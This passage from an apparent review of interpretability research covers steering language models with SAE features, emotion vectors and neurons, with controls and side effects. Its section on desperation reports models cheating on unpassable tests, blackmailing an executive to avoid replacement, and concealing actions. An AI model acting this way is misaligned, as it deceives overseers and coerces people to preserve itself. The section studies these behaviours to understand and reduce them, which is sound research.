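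At +1000 the disclaimers disappeared, but none of the answers were intact, so this does not count as a successful correction. An answer counted as intact if it repeated no five-word sequence and at least 60% of its words were distinct. Even at +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, and most of the others repeated the same phrases about pondering and self-examination.

The usual automatic check missed this almost entirely. It flags answers that are very short, repeat one word six times in a row or contain a long run of one character, so answers that repeat whole phrases pass. Measuring how well the unsteered model predicts the text was even more misleading. This measure gave the contemplative answers far worse scores than one feature's output of single words separated by commas, because repetitive text is easy to predict. A developer who relied on either check could choose a strength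 that removed the disclaimers by ruining the answers.

The original label was also questionable. When the researchers gave the feature's most typical answers to two new LLM labellers, both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. With that label, the contemplative voice at +500 would have been unsurprising. The Qwen result is therefore partly due to a poor label, not only to the feature's effect changing with strength.

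A disclaimer feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. When the researchers turned it down to −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share in which the model spoke mainly as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. Word variety stayed at 98% of normal, and 89% of the answers were intact. At least 61% of the answers must have contained both the new voice and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as a replacement for the disclaimers. The measured fall in disclaimers may also be too large, because the detector looks for phrases such as "I don't have feelings" and might miss "we don't have feelings".

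It is unclear how common such changes are. The researchers tested Qwen's 50 highest-ranked features at five strengths and found no other case of a feature switching the model to a different, coherent style. However, Qwen's text had usually deteriorated by the time its style changed, and the detection rule they had fixed in advance also missed the disclaimer feature. The search is therefore weak evidence about models that stay coherent over a wider range, as Claude 3 Sonnet did between −5 and 5 on Anthropic's scale.

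### Three features together

The disclaimer feature's direction is almost perpendicular to the directions of two other features, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted all three at a strength of 500 and gave Qwen three open questions and three practical tasks. The tasks were to write a recipe for tomato soup, explain a car engine and describe how to change a flat tyre.

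Subtracting any one of the features at this strength left the practical answers intact. Subtracting them in pairs left most recipes and tyre instructions readable, but every pair broke the engine explanation. Subtracting all three produced recipes with the usual layout but meaningless contents, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+", and an engine explanation that kept repeating "high-pressure".

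These comparisons are unequal, because a sum of three directions is longer than one. From the cosine similarities between the features, the length of the sum is

$$\sqrt{3+2(-0.018+0.236+0.110)}\approx 1.91 .$$

Steering with all three features at 500 therefore moves the activation by about 955, almost as far as steering with one feature at 1,000. This is a large change, since Qwen's activations had an average length of about 1,577 on these prompts, so the researchers compared the three features with other interventions of about the same size.

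| Intervention | Answers with placeholder text | Answers flagged as broken | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three linked features | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

Placeholder text was about 40 times as common with the three features as with random directions. The real difference is probably larger, because five of the six random cases were false alarms, such as an ordinary abbreviation in brackets. On the recipe prompt alone, the figures were 4 of 12 with the features and 2 of 400 with random directions. The size of the push therefore does not explain the placeholder text.

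It does explain much of the general damage. All the interventions in the table harmed the answers, and the sets of unrelated features triggered the standard check more often than the linked ones did. The placeholder detector is also biased towards the result it was meant to test. One of its patterns is "Vc." followed by a number, which the researchers almost certainly took from the outputs of the three linked features. Other interventions could have produced equally strange text that matched none of the detector's patterns.

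The same correction for size changes the results when the features are turned up. At +500, the three features together put philosophical vocabulary into 89% of the practical answers, while the philosophy feature alone put it into none. At +1000, the philosophy feature's push was about as large as that of the three together at +500, and it put philosophical vocabulary into 56% of the answers.

In Gemma, turning up three such features at 200 broke 58% of the practical answers, compared with 2% for random directions of the same total size. One recipe became "Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". A single feature broke none of the answers at 200 but 39% at 400, which is a slightly larger push than the three together. In Llama, subtracting three features broke 5 of 24 answers, an equally large subtraction of one feature broke 3, and random directions broke none, so there is little sign that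 combining features had an effect of its own. Across the three models, feature directions can do more harm than random ones, but the results only partly support the idea that combining features does something a larger dose of one would not.

### Whether to correct every linked feature

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can substitute for one another. With one suppressed, the model can still fill in a recipe using the other two, but with all three suppressed, it has only the template left. If they are right, correcting every feature linked to a behaviour could destroy an ability that no single-feature test had shown to be at risk.

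But the experiment pushed the model far beyond the point at which the features are absent. The philosophy feature's average activity was only about 12 units higher in answers with the philosophical vocabulary than in answers to practical tasks. If its decoder direction has a length of about 1, as is usual for this type of SAE, subtracting 500 removes roughly forty times that difference. Showing that recipes depend on these features would require setting all three to zero and checking whether the recipes still fail. The features rank highly because they are less active in practical answers, so setting them to zero might change very little.

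*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports a joint test that does use ablation. In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to work out from examples in the prompt which label goes with which set of words. The researchers found nine features that were active on nearly every prompt and zeroed them all at the last token. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18%, whereas zeroing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average. A small set of features can therefore be essential to a task, though the researchers did not claim that each feature was necessary on its own. They chose these features because they were active during the task, which was not how Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the features they subtracted from recipes.

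Some corrections in earlier sections changed many features without a similar collapse. Marks and colleagues zeroed 55 at once in a classifier, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu held 20 near their original activity during fine-tuning. Both methods keep features within a normal range. The Qwen result is mainly a warning about subtracting a large fixed amount of several features. Anyone who does this should at least lower the strength as the set grows. For $k$ perpendicular features, dividing each strength by $\sqrt{k}$ keeps the total push the same length.

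The evidence is also thin. The seven placeholder answers came from 72 answers to six prompts, and four of the seven were tomato soup recipes. All three models are small. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers used SAEs trained on the base models, before chat training, which may have made the features less accurate.

### The same feature in different contexts

A feature's effect can also depend on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduces a way to measure this, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. The researchers remove one feature from an SAE's reconstruction of the activation, in up to 64 contexts where it is active, and record the change in the score of every token in the vocabulary. In context $i$, the effect is the vector

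$$\Delta_i=\text{logits without the feature}-\text{logits with it}.$$

They then average the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j).$$

If removing the feature always shifts the scores in the same direction, $C$ is 1. If the shifts are perpendicular, it is 0.

A feature with a low value can still be useful. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it lowers the score of "apple" in one context and "car" in another. The two effects are perpendicular, although the feature did the same job both times. The researchers call such features pointer-like, and contrast them with value-like features, which represent a fixed piece of information such as a city's country.

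The researchers expected value-like features to have the more consistent effects. They tested 10,632 of these features across three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and only 25 shifted the output in one consistent direction. About 19% had effects that varied within a small number of dimensions, and most of the others had no clear pattern. Of 239 pointer-like features, three had effects in a single consistent direction. The researchers studied one layer of one model, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

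This result is less discouraging for steering than it sounds, because the measure covers the whole vocabulary and a correction needs to be consistent only in the behaviour it targets. Removing a disclaimer feature might always make an answer less likely to begin "As an AI", even if its effects on thousands of other tokens varied from prompt to prompt. But the result does mean that a feature's average effect over a few similar prompts is a weak guide to its effect on different ones, and that off-target effects are likely to vary too.

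### When ablation finds nothing

Ablation can also mislead, although its absence was the objection to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's joint test. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-3-4B's default assistant with the characters the model plays and the stories it writes. They chose not to test features by ablation because they expected it to miss real causes. Feature splitting can leave other features carrying the same information, and the model can also recover the information from other tokens. If a prompt tells the model to be a dog named Poppy, several later tokens may carry that fact, so attention can still retrieve it after it is removed from one of them.

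Danilov and colleagues found in a preliminary check that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They give no figures and don't say how they established the tie. If they did so by steering, the model may normally produce the behaviour in some other way. Ablating the feature at every token, together with the most similar features, would help show whether the first ablation had missed a real cause.

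*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives a toy example in which ablation and steering disagree for a different reason. A small network stored two concepts as opposite directions. SAE feature activations cannot be negative, so the feature aligned with one concept never fired when the other was present. Ablating that feature had no effect on the other concept, but steering along the same line changed it strongly and specifically. Bal found this in five pairs of concepts.

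Danilov and colleagues steered in both directions, at twice each feature's peak activity. A direction passed if an LLM judge found a consistent change in at least 10 of 12 answers, in at least two of six groups. In an early layer, 36 of 50 random directions also passed, as did 30 of 50 in a middle layer and 20 of 50 in a later one. A consistent effect at such strengths is therefore weak evidence that a direction corresponds to anything meaningful in the model.

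The kind of effect was more informative. None of the 86 random directions that passed made a character behave like the default assistant, for instance by acknowledging that it was an AI. If such effects were as common among random directions as among the selected features, we would expect three or four. Finding none is reasonably good, though not conclusive, evidence that the selected features are special.

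Steering features in both directions also revealed effects that one would not expect from their labels. Of the 92 features that made writing more vivid, eleven brought back the assistant's voice when turned down. With one of them turned down, the model described how it would play a character instead of speaking as the character. Someone who turns these features down to make the model's prose plainer could therefore introduce unwanted commentary of this kind.

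### One direction, four tasks

All the methods in this section treat a feature as a direction with a strength. Anthropic's Chris Olah set out two claims behind this practice in 2024: a stronger feature appears as a larger multiple of the same direction, and two features present together appear as the sum of their directions. Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples to both in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

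Hewitt trained a single vector $v$ and four strengths, so that adding $\alpha_1v$ steers a language model towards one task, $\alpha_2v$ towards a second, and so on. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but when added together steer towards a third, unrelated task.

This is possible because the layers after the intervention are not linear. Suppose that $x$ is the amount of a direction in the activation, and that a later layer computes

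$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x-1)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)+\text{ReLU}(x-3).$$

The result is 0 when $x$ is below 1 or above 3, and peaks at 1 when $x=2$. A model with several such responses at different values of $x$ could do something different at each strength. Similarly, $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 0 if only one direction is present with strength 1, but 1 if both are.

One objection is that these vectors may not be directions the model uses, because training produced them specifically to behave this way. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to consider SAE directions, or differences between average activations, more natural than trained vectors. Trained vectors often steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt therefore asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

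In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts, made by four methods for Gemma-2-2B, and broke them down into SAE features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was no better than chance. Steering vectors and SAE features for the same concept thus usually have little in common, but this doesn't show which of them, if either, matches what the model uses.

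One could call a direction natural at a given strength if ordinary text produces similar activations. This definition would separate features within their observed range from most strong interventions, whether the direction came from an SAE or from training. Many of the steering experiments in earlier sections would then count as unnatural too, because they pushed features well past their usual maximum.

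Hewitt acknowledges that some directions may still behave linearly. The counterexamples show that a model can respond to one direction in several unrelated ways, but not how often this happens with SAE features. Qwen's disclaimer feature is a milder example that nobody trained for the purpose, though the model's output had largely deteriorated by the time the effect changed. In practice, a correction that works at one strength may not produce a weaker version of the same effect at half that strength, and two corrections that work separately may not work together.

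### Checks before trusting a feature

These results suggest five checks for any feature that has passed an initial steering test:

1. Steer at several strengths in both directions, and read some of the answers at each. Measure the variety of words as well as looking for loops.
2. Repeat the test with random directions of the same total length. Decide what counts as damage before seeing the outputs, so that the measure doesn't favour one intervention.
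3. Ablate the feature at every token, first alone and then with similar features. If only steering has an effect, describe the feature as a way to change the behaviour, not as its cause.
4. Test the complete correction at the strengths intended for use, including on tasks that have nothing to do with the behaviour.
5. Use varied prompts and report the results for each kind, since a good average can hide prompts on which the correction fails or backfires.

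The number of answers matters as much as the choice of checks. If a correction causes no failures in $n$ independent answers, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. Twelve recipes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate above 20%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such recipes.

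## Human word meanings compared with the model's own

In nearly every case so far, a person or a language model looked at what a feature seemed to mean before deciding whether to keep it. This choice can fail because the label is poor, as with the "references to coffee" feature that also responded to "coffin", and better labelling would fix that. It can also fail because the model organises meaning differently from people. Better labelling would not solve this problem, because no short label will fit well.

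### Placing words on scales

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared the positions of words inside a model with survey ratings from 1,750 people in the United States. The participants rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers used 301 of the words and 28 of the scales, and ran their main tests on Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

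They worked with the models' input embeddings. To find the direction for a scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, calculated the difference between the two embeddings $w_j^+$ and $w_j^-$ in each pair, scaled it to length 1, and averaged the results:

$$d=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{w_j^+-w_j^-}{\|w_j^+-w_j^-\|}.$$

A word's position on the scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and $d$. These positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Kozlowski and colleagues consider this a strong match, since such ratings are noisy. But on the scales with the lowest correlations, the positions account for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

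The model did better at reproducing which meanings go together. People who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind, so the 28 scales correlate with one another. The correlations calculated from the survey agreed at 0.82 with those calculated from the positions in the 12-billion-parameter model.

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people's ratings of words on dozens of scales largely reduce to three dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in language models using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scales that account for the most variation. Three components covered 40% to 55% of the variation in the models, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first component was clearly good versus bad, and the third roughly matched activity. The second reflected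 vibrancy more than strength, since its main scales were blank–colourful and bland–savoury.

Three dimensions therefore account for about half of this structure in the models, and somewhat more in the survey. But the researchers chose the scales before they looked at the model, so the study can show that a model has positions on human scales but cannot find distinctions that only the model makes. Embeddings also contain no context, and the relations between meanings may change in the later layers, where most steering takes place.

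### How a push spreads

If two scales overlap, moving a word along one also moves it along the other. Suppose that the directions for beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel, $d_1$ and $d_2$, each have length 1 and a cosine of 0.4. Adding 10 units of the first to an embedding $w$ changes its projection on the second by 4:

$$(w+10\,d_1)\cdot d_2 = w\cdot d_2+10\times0.4 .$$

This follows from geometry and would be true of any two vectors. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the model's answers change too. They moved a word's embedding along one scale by 35% of the embedding's length, restored its original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind".

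Across all pairs of scales, the off-target effect grew roughly in proportion to the cosine. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned pairs had average off-target effects of about 10 percentage points. The effects were smaller in the two larger models but followed the same pattern, as did those in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

Many pairs of scales had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, so 0.4 is relatively high. Even 0.1 is far more than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The overlap therefore reflects related meanings rather than a lack of dimensions. A developer can calculate these cosines before steering to anticipate some side effects. For example, the cosine between Anthropic's anti-abortion feature and its immigration features would help show why steering the anti-abortion feature changed answers about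 immigration.

One can also cancel a particular overlap. Pushing the word 10 units along $d_1-0.4\,d_2$ moves it by 8.4 on the first scale and 0 on the second. But the overlap may be part of what the word "beautiful" means to people. When Kozlowski and colleagues used whitening to remove correlations between directions across the whole space, the average correlation with the human ratings fell by about 20%.

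### Training features to overlap less

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduced the overlap during training instead. They added a penalty to the SAE's training objective for every pair of features whose directions are not perpendicular:

$$\lambda\sum_{j<k}(d_j\cdot d_k)^2 .$$

Their mathematical argument compares the output after an edit with what it would be if the edit had changed only its target. Under the assumption that activations are linear combinations of features, they derive an upper limit on the average difference. The part of this limit that depends on the edit is proportional to

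$$\delta^2(n-1)\mu ,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the edit, $n$ is the number of features and $\mu$ is the average squared cosine between them. Halving every cosine would cut this part to a quarter.

The features cannot all be perpendicular, because the SAE had 65,536 of them and Gemma-2-2B's activations have only 2,304 coordinates. Even the best arrangement leaves a typical cosine of about 0.02. At that cosine, a push of 10 along one feature would move the projection on another by about 0.2, compared with 4 in the example above.

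Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an existing SAE with this penalty on mathematics problems and inserted it halfway through the model, so that all information had to pass through it. They then fine-tuned the model around the SAE with the feature directions fixed. As a test, they found 12 features for men's first names and swapped one for another while the model solved word problems. Over 3,960 swaps, the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strictest penalty and 62.2% with none. Accuracy on the problems was about the same. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still calculated the right number of pages in his letters.

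Names are an easy case, because the name in a word problem has no effect on the answer. The test does not show that one could change a quantity or an assumption without disturbing the rest of the reasoning. A measure of how much of the original answer remained after the swap improved only slightly, from 0.763 to 0.773, and the two weaker penalties lowered it. Because the method retrains the model, it may also alter the misbehaviour a developer wanted to study.

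The whitening result also raises the concern that separating "kind" from "beautiful" might lose something that matters to people, although separating "Mike" from "aquarium" does not. The loss could be smaller with this method because the model could adapt to the new directions, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the embeddings of a finished model. Repeating the comparison with human ratings on the retrained model would test this.

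### Categories that match and judgements that do not

A feature's label usually names a category, and *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models group things into the same categories as people do. The study used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. It grouped the items by their embeddings in more than 40 models and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average score was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. Size was not decisive, since BERT-large scored 0.60 with only 340 million parameters.

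Agreement was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues ranked the items in each category by how similar their embeddings were to the embedding of the category's name, then compared this ranking with people's ratings of typicality. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. It was even lower in the layers that separated the categories best than in the input embeddings.

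If SAE features follow the same pattern, a label such as "birds" may be right about the general subject but wrong about which birds activate the feature most. However, a model could represent typicality in ways other than the similarity between "robin" and "bird". A model that gives human-like answers when asked which bird is more typical must hold that information somewhere, even if this similarity doesn't reflect it.

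Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress meaning more than people do. They score a set of categories $C$ for the items $X$ by

$$\mathcal L=I(X;C)+\beta\cdot\text{spread},$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the information that an item's category gives about which item it is, and the spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. Lower is better, and the groups found in the models scored lower than the human categories. But the method almost guarantees this result. The grouping algorithm looks for clusters with little spread in the model's embeddings, whereas people formed their categories without any reference to those embeddings.

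Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, start from the view that human categories come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. They found that larger models trained to follow instructions tended to name colours more as English speakers do. They also gave models random systems of colour names and had them learn and pass on the names repeatedly. The systems became more efficient, as they do in experiments with people, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of systems found in human languages, while the other models settled on simple ones. The match between human and model categories thus varies with the model and the subject, so a poor match in one case does not rule out a good match in another.

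*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on steering. It compared how people and models judge the similarity of 46 roughly round objects, some plants and some artefacts. On each trial, a person or model saw a reference object and chose which of two others was more similar to it, either in size or in kind. If the reference were an orange, for example, a watermelon would match it in kind and a tennis ball in size. From thousands of such choices, the researchers built a two-dimensional map of the objects for each human or model condition. They compared the maps using a squared correlation, where 1 means the maps are identical after rotation and rescaling.

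When the prompt did not specify size or kind, the models' maps had a squared correlation of 0.50 with the human map for kind and 0.02 with the human map for size. Prompting made Gemma 2 judge by the intended attribute more accurately than any steering method, including steering with SAE features in the 9-billion-parameter model. No method produced maps that matched the human ones well, especially for size. Accuracy also did not reliably predict how well the maps matched. In the larger model, two steering methods with similar accuracy had squared correlations of 0.441 and 0.095.

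Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people judging size are still influenced by what kind of thing they are judging, whereas a well-prompted model can consider almost nothing but size. If so, the model differs from people because it follows the instruction more strictly, and better feature labels would not change that. A developer may not want to change it, since anyone who needs accurate judgements of size should prefer the model's behaviour to the human pattern.

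### Steering vectors without the matching feature

Shukla found that steering vectors for a concept almost never contain the SAE feature for the same concept, which is the most direct challenge to choosing features by meaning. Shukla tested concepts from AxBench and from CryptoBench, a set of security concepts, at five layers, and recovered the matching feature no more often than chance at any of them.

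The vectors trained with gradients had the largest effects on behaviour, but they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Some of the other vectors appeared to overlap with SAE features, though most of those features were about formatting and syntax.

Whether this is a fact about the model depends on what counts as the right feature. AxBench's automatically written label may be wrong, or it may correctly describe what Arad and colleagues call an input feature, which is active when the model reads about a concept. A vector that makes a model write about baseball need not contain a feature that is active when the model reads about baseball.

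The failure may also come from the SAE, which may have split the concept among several features or learned an arbitrary set of features. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn substantially different features. An SAE learns to break down activations, but a steering vector is a difference between activations or the product of separate training. Because feature activities cannot be negative, the SAE may represent such a vector badly.

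Further experiments could separate these explanations:

| Possible reason for the failure | Where the problem lies | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature wrongly | Labelling | Recovery rises after people check and correct the labels |
| The feature detects the concept but does not produce it | Choice of feature | Recovery rises among features that steer well |
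| The SAE split the concept or learned arbitrary features | SAE | Recovery rises when similar features count as matches, or varies between SAEs |
| The model can produce the concept in several ways | Model | Recovery stays low for well-labelled features that steer well, in several SAEs |

Labels can be quite good at describing what activates a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues scored features in image models by how similar their most activating images were. They showed people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on a single concept. The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases, and SAE features scored far higher than the models' original neurons. This is evidence that SAEs can find groupings that people recognise, at least in images. We can infer little from it about how the features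 affect the output, and in language models an SAE's interpretability is only weakly related to how well its features steer.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* also gives evidence for a difference inside the model, without relying on SAEs or their labels. It studies attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. When a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, researchers can combine the outputs of certain heads into a vector that makes the model perform the task. The vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same task were nearly perpendicular. The heads that represented the task's concept more consistently across formats were mostly different from the heads that drove performance.

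A model can therefore represent a concept in one way and act on it in another. This makes the last explanation in the table plausible, but does not show how much of Shukla's result that explanation accounts for. Training also selects a steering vector for its effect on the output, so any part of the vector that later layers ignore can point in an arbitrary direction unrelated to meaning.

### Desperation and cheating in Claude

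Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) includes a case where choosing directions by name would probably have missed an important one. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back through the model and used the activations to find one direction per emotion. Researchers can steer with these "emotion vectors" just as they can with SAE features.

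To check what the vectors track, the team measured their activity on prompts that differed only in a number. As the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking increased from prompt to prompt, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

In one experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no legitimate solution could pass them all. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered a cheating solution, and subsided once that solution had passed. Turning this vector up made the model cheat more often, and turning up the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

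In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it.

Someone listing features that might cause cheating would probably think of deception, shortcuts and software tests, and might never consider desperation. Reading the model's answers would not always reveal it. Turning "calm" down produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters, but turning "desperate" up sometimes produced just as much cheating with composed, methodical reasoning. The effects of other emotions are also easy to misjudge. Turning "nervous" down increased blackmail, so a developer who wanted a more relaxed assistant could make it more dangerous. Moderately increasing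 "anger" also increased blackmail, but after a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

The model's concepts could still match ours. People also cheat when they are desperate, and Anthropic argues that the model learned such links from human writing. If so, the label is right, and the mistake would be to search only for labels that resemble the misbehaviour. As with the provocative feature, the useful direction represents a state or tone that accompanies the bad behaviour.

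*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* compares the two kinds of direction in a small experiment on Gemma 3 12B. Without steering, the model blackmailed an executive in 67% of runs. A direction for "about to blackmail" could distinguish the runs that would end in blackmail with an AUROC of 0.74, but subtracting it only lowered the rate to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise. Ablating it in every layer eliminated blackmail, but only because the output became gibberish. Steering towards calm along a "desperate versus calm" direction, built from 20 pairs of sentences, reduced blackmail to 13% while every answer stayed coherent. Steering towards desperate raised it to 80%.

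With 15 to 20 runs per condition, the fall to 13% is convincing, but the rise to 80% could easily be due to chance. Steering towards calm at twice the strength eliminated blackmail and left 73% of answers coherent. Steering along four random directions of the same size left no answers coherent, so the effect of calm was not just general damage.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so a push of 10 along either one moves the projection on the other by 7.5, but only one of them changed the behaviour much. The cosine predicts how much a push along one direction moves the activation along the other, while the later layers determine the effect on the output. The comparison is imperfect because the two directions were derived and applied at different layers and scales.

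Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether "desperate" is the right label. The model may represent the situation it is in, such as having few options left, and the emotion vector may pick this up because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering alone cannot rule this out. If the "desperate" vector had a cosine of 0.4 with a direction for "no legitimate option left", pushing the model's activations 10 units along the vector would also move them 4 units along that direction, and that movement could cause the cheating.

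Peiris supports this reading with results from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. In other tests, positive emotions increased destructive actions, while negative emotions and a "perfectionist" personality vector reduced them. These results fit Peiris's account, but they are weak evidence against reading the vectors as emotions. People can also be satisfied with bad work, act rashly when they are happy, or become careful for different reasons. An account based on situations is also flexible enough to fit almost any of these patterns.

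Peiris raises a stronger objection to the method. Vectors built from 171 emotion words cannot reveal any direction in the model that is perpendicular to all of those vectors. The 28 scales in the study by Kozlowski and colleagues have the same limitation. In Mythos Preview, an SAE feature for unsafe and risky code had a cosine of only about 0.13 with its closest emotion vectors, so no single emotion vector accounts for much of that feature's direction.

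Anthropic reported SAE features but no emotion vectors for the episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, and Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in those episodes too. If they stayed flat while the features for concealment were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of misbehaviour. For the cheating episodes, Peiris suggests checking whether SAE features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does. If they do, desperation is more likely to be a by-product of the model's situation than the cause of the cheating. Steering towards calm could still help in that case, but there would be less reason to expect it to work where people would not describe the model as desperate.

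## Choosing neurons instead of learned features

Some of the difficulties in earlier sections may come from the SAE rather than from the language model. An SAE can split a concept among several features, let a specific feature absorb part of a general one, and leave part of the activation unexplained. In 2026, several research groups returned to the model's own neurons, which require no second network.

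### What a neuron adds

The MLP in each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron $n$ computes one number, its activity $a_n$, and adds that multiple of a fixed output vector $w_n$ to the residual stream. The MLP's whole contribution at a token is the sum

$$M_t=\sum_n a_n w_n .$$

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with $w_n$ in place of the decoder direction, but it is exact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic Fellows Program) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The vector is always the same, and the context determines how much of it the model adds.

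In models such as Llama and Qwen, the activity is the product of two factors:

$$a_n=\text{SiLU}(g_n\cdot x)\,(u_n\cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP, and $g_n$ and $u_n$ are learned. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If $u_n\cdot x=-2$ and $g_n\cdot x=3$, the activity is about −5.7. If $g_n\cdot x=-3$ instead, the activity is about 0.3. A neuron with negative activity adds a negative multiple of its output vector, so researchers often treat a neuron's positive and negative activity, called its poles, as separate units.

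There are two ways to use a neuron for a correction. One can multiply its activity by a factor $\alpha$, or add its output vector at every token:

$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,a_n w_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h+c\,w_n .$$

The first keeps the gate, so it changes nothing on tokens where the neuron is inactive. The second discards the gate and uses the neuron only for its direction, like any SAE feature.

### Why researchers set neurons aside

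Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recounts how the leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Early results on language models were just as discouraging. In 2023, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

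Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a redesigned model with the same size and training data. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

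These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job that grew, but someone reading only the final list of texts could reasonably call it two jobs.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid some of this ambiguity by looking at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B activates on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Its automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time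 or less, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

### A circuit of a hundred neurons

Neurons may also have looked worse than they were because researchers measured the wrong quantities. According to Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, earlier comparisons with SAEs used the coordinates of $M_t$, each of which adds together contributions from all the neurons. They used the neurons' activities $a_n$ instead. The model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that the coordinates of $M_t$ lack.

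They compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B with the subject–verb task from Marks and colleagues, in which "The secretaries near the cars" should be followed by "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked units by attribution using 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept the top units, set the rest to their average values, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

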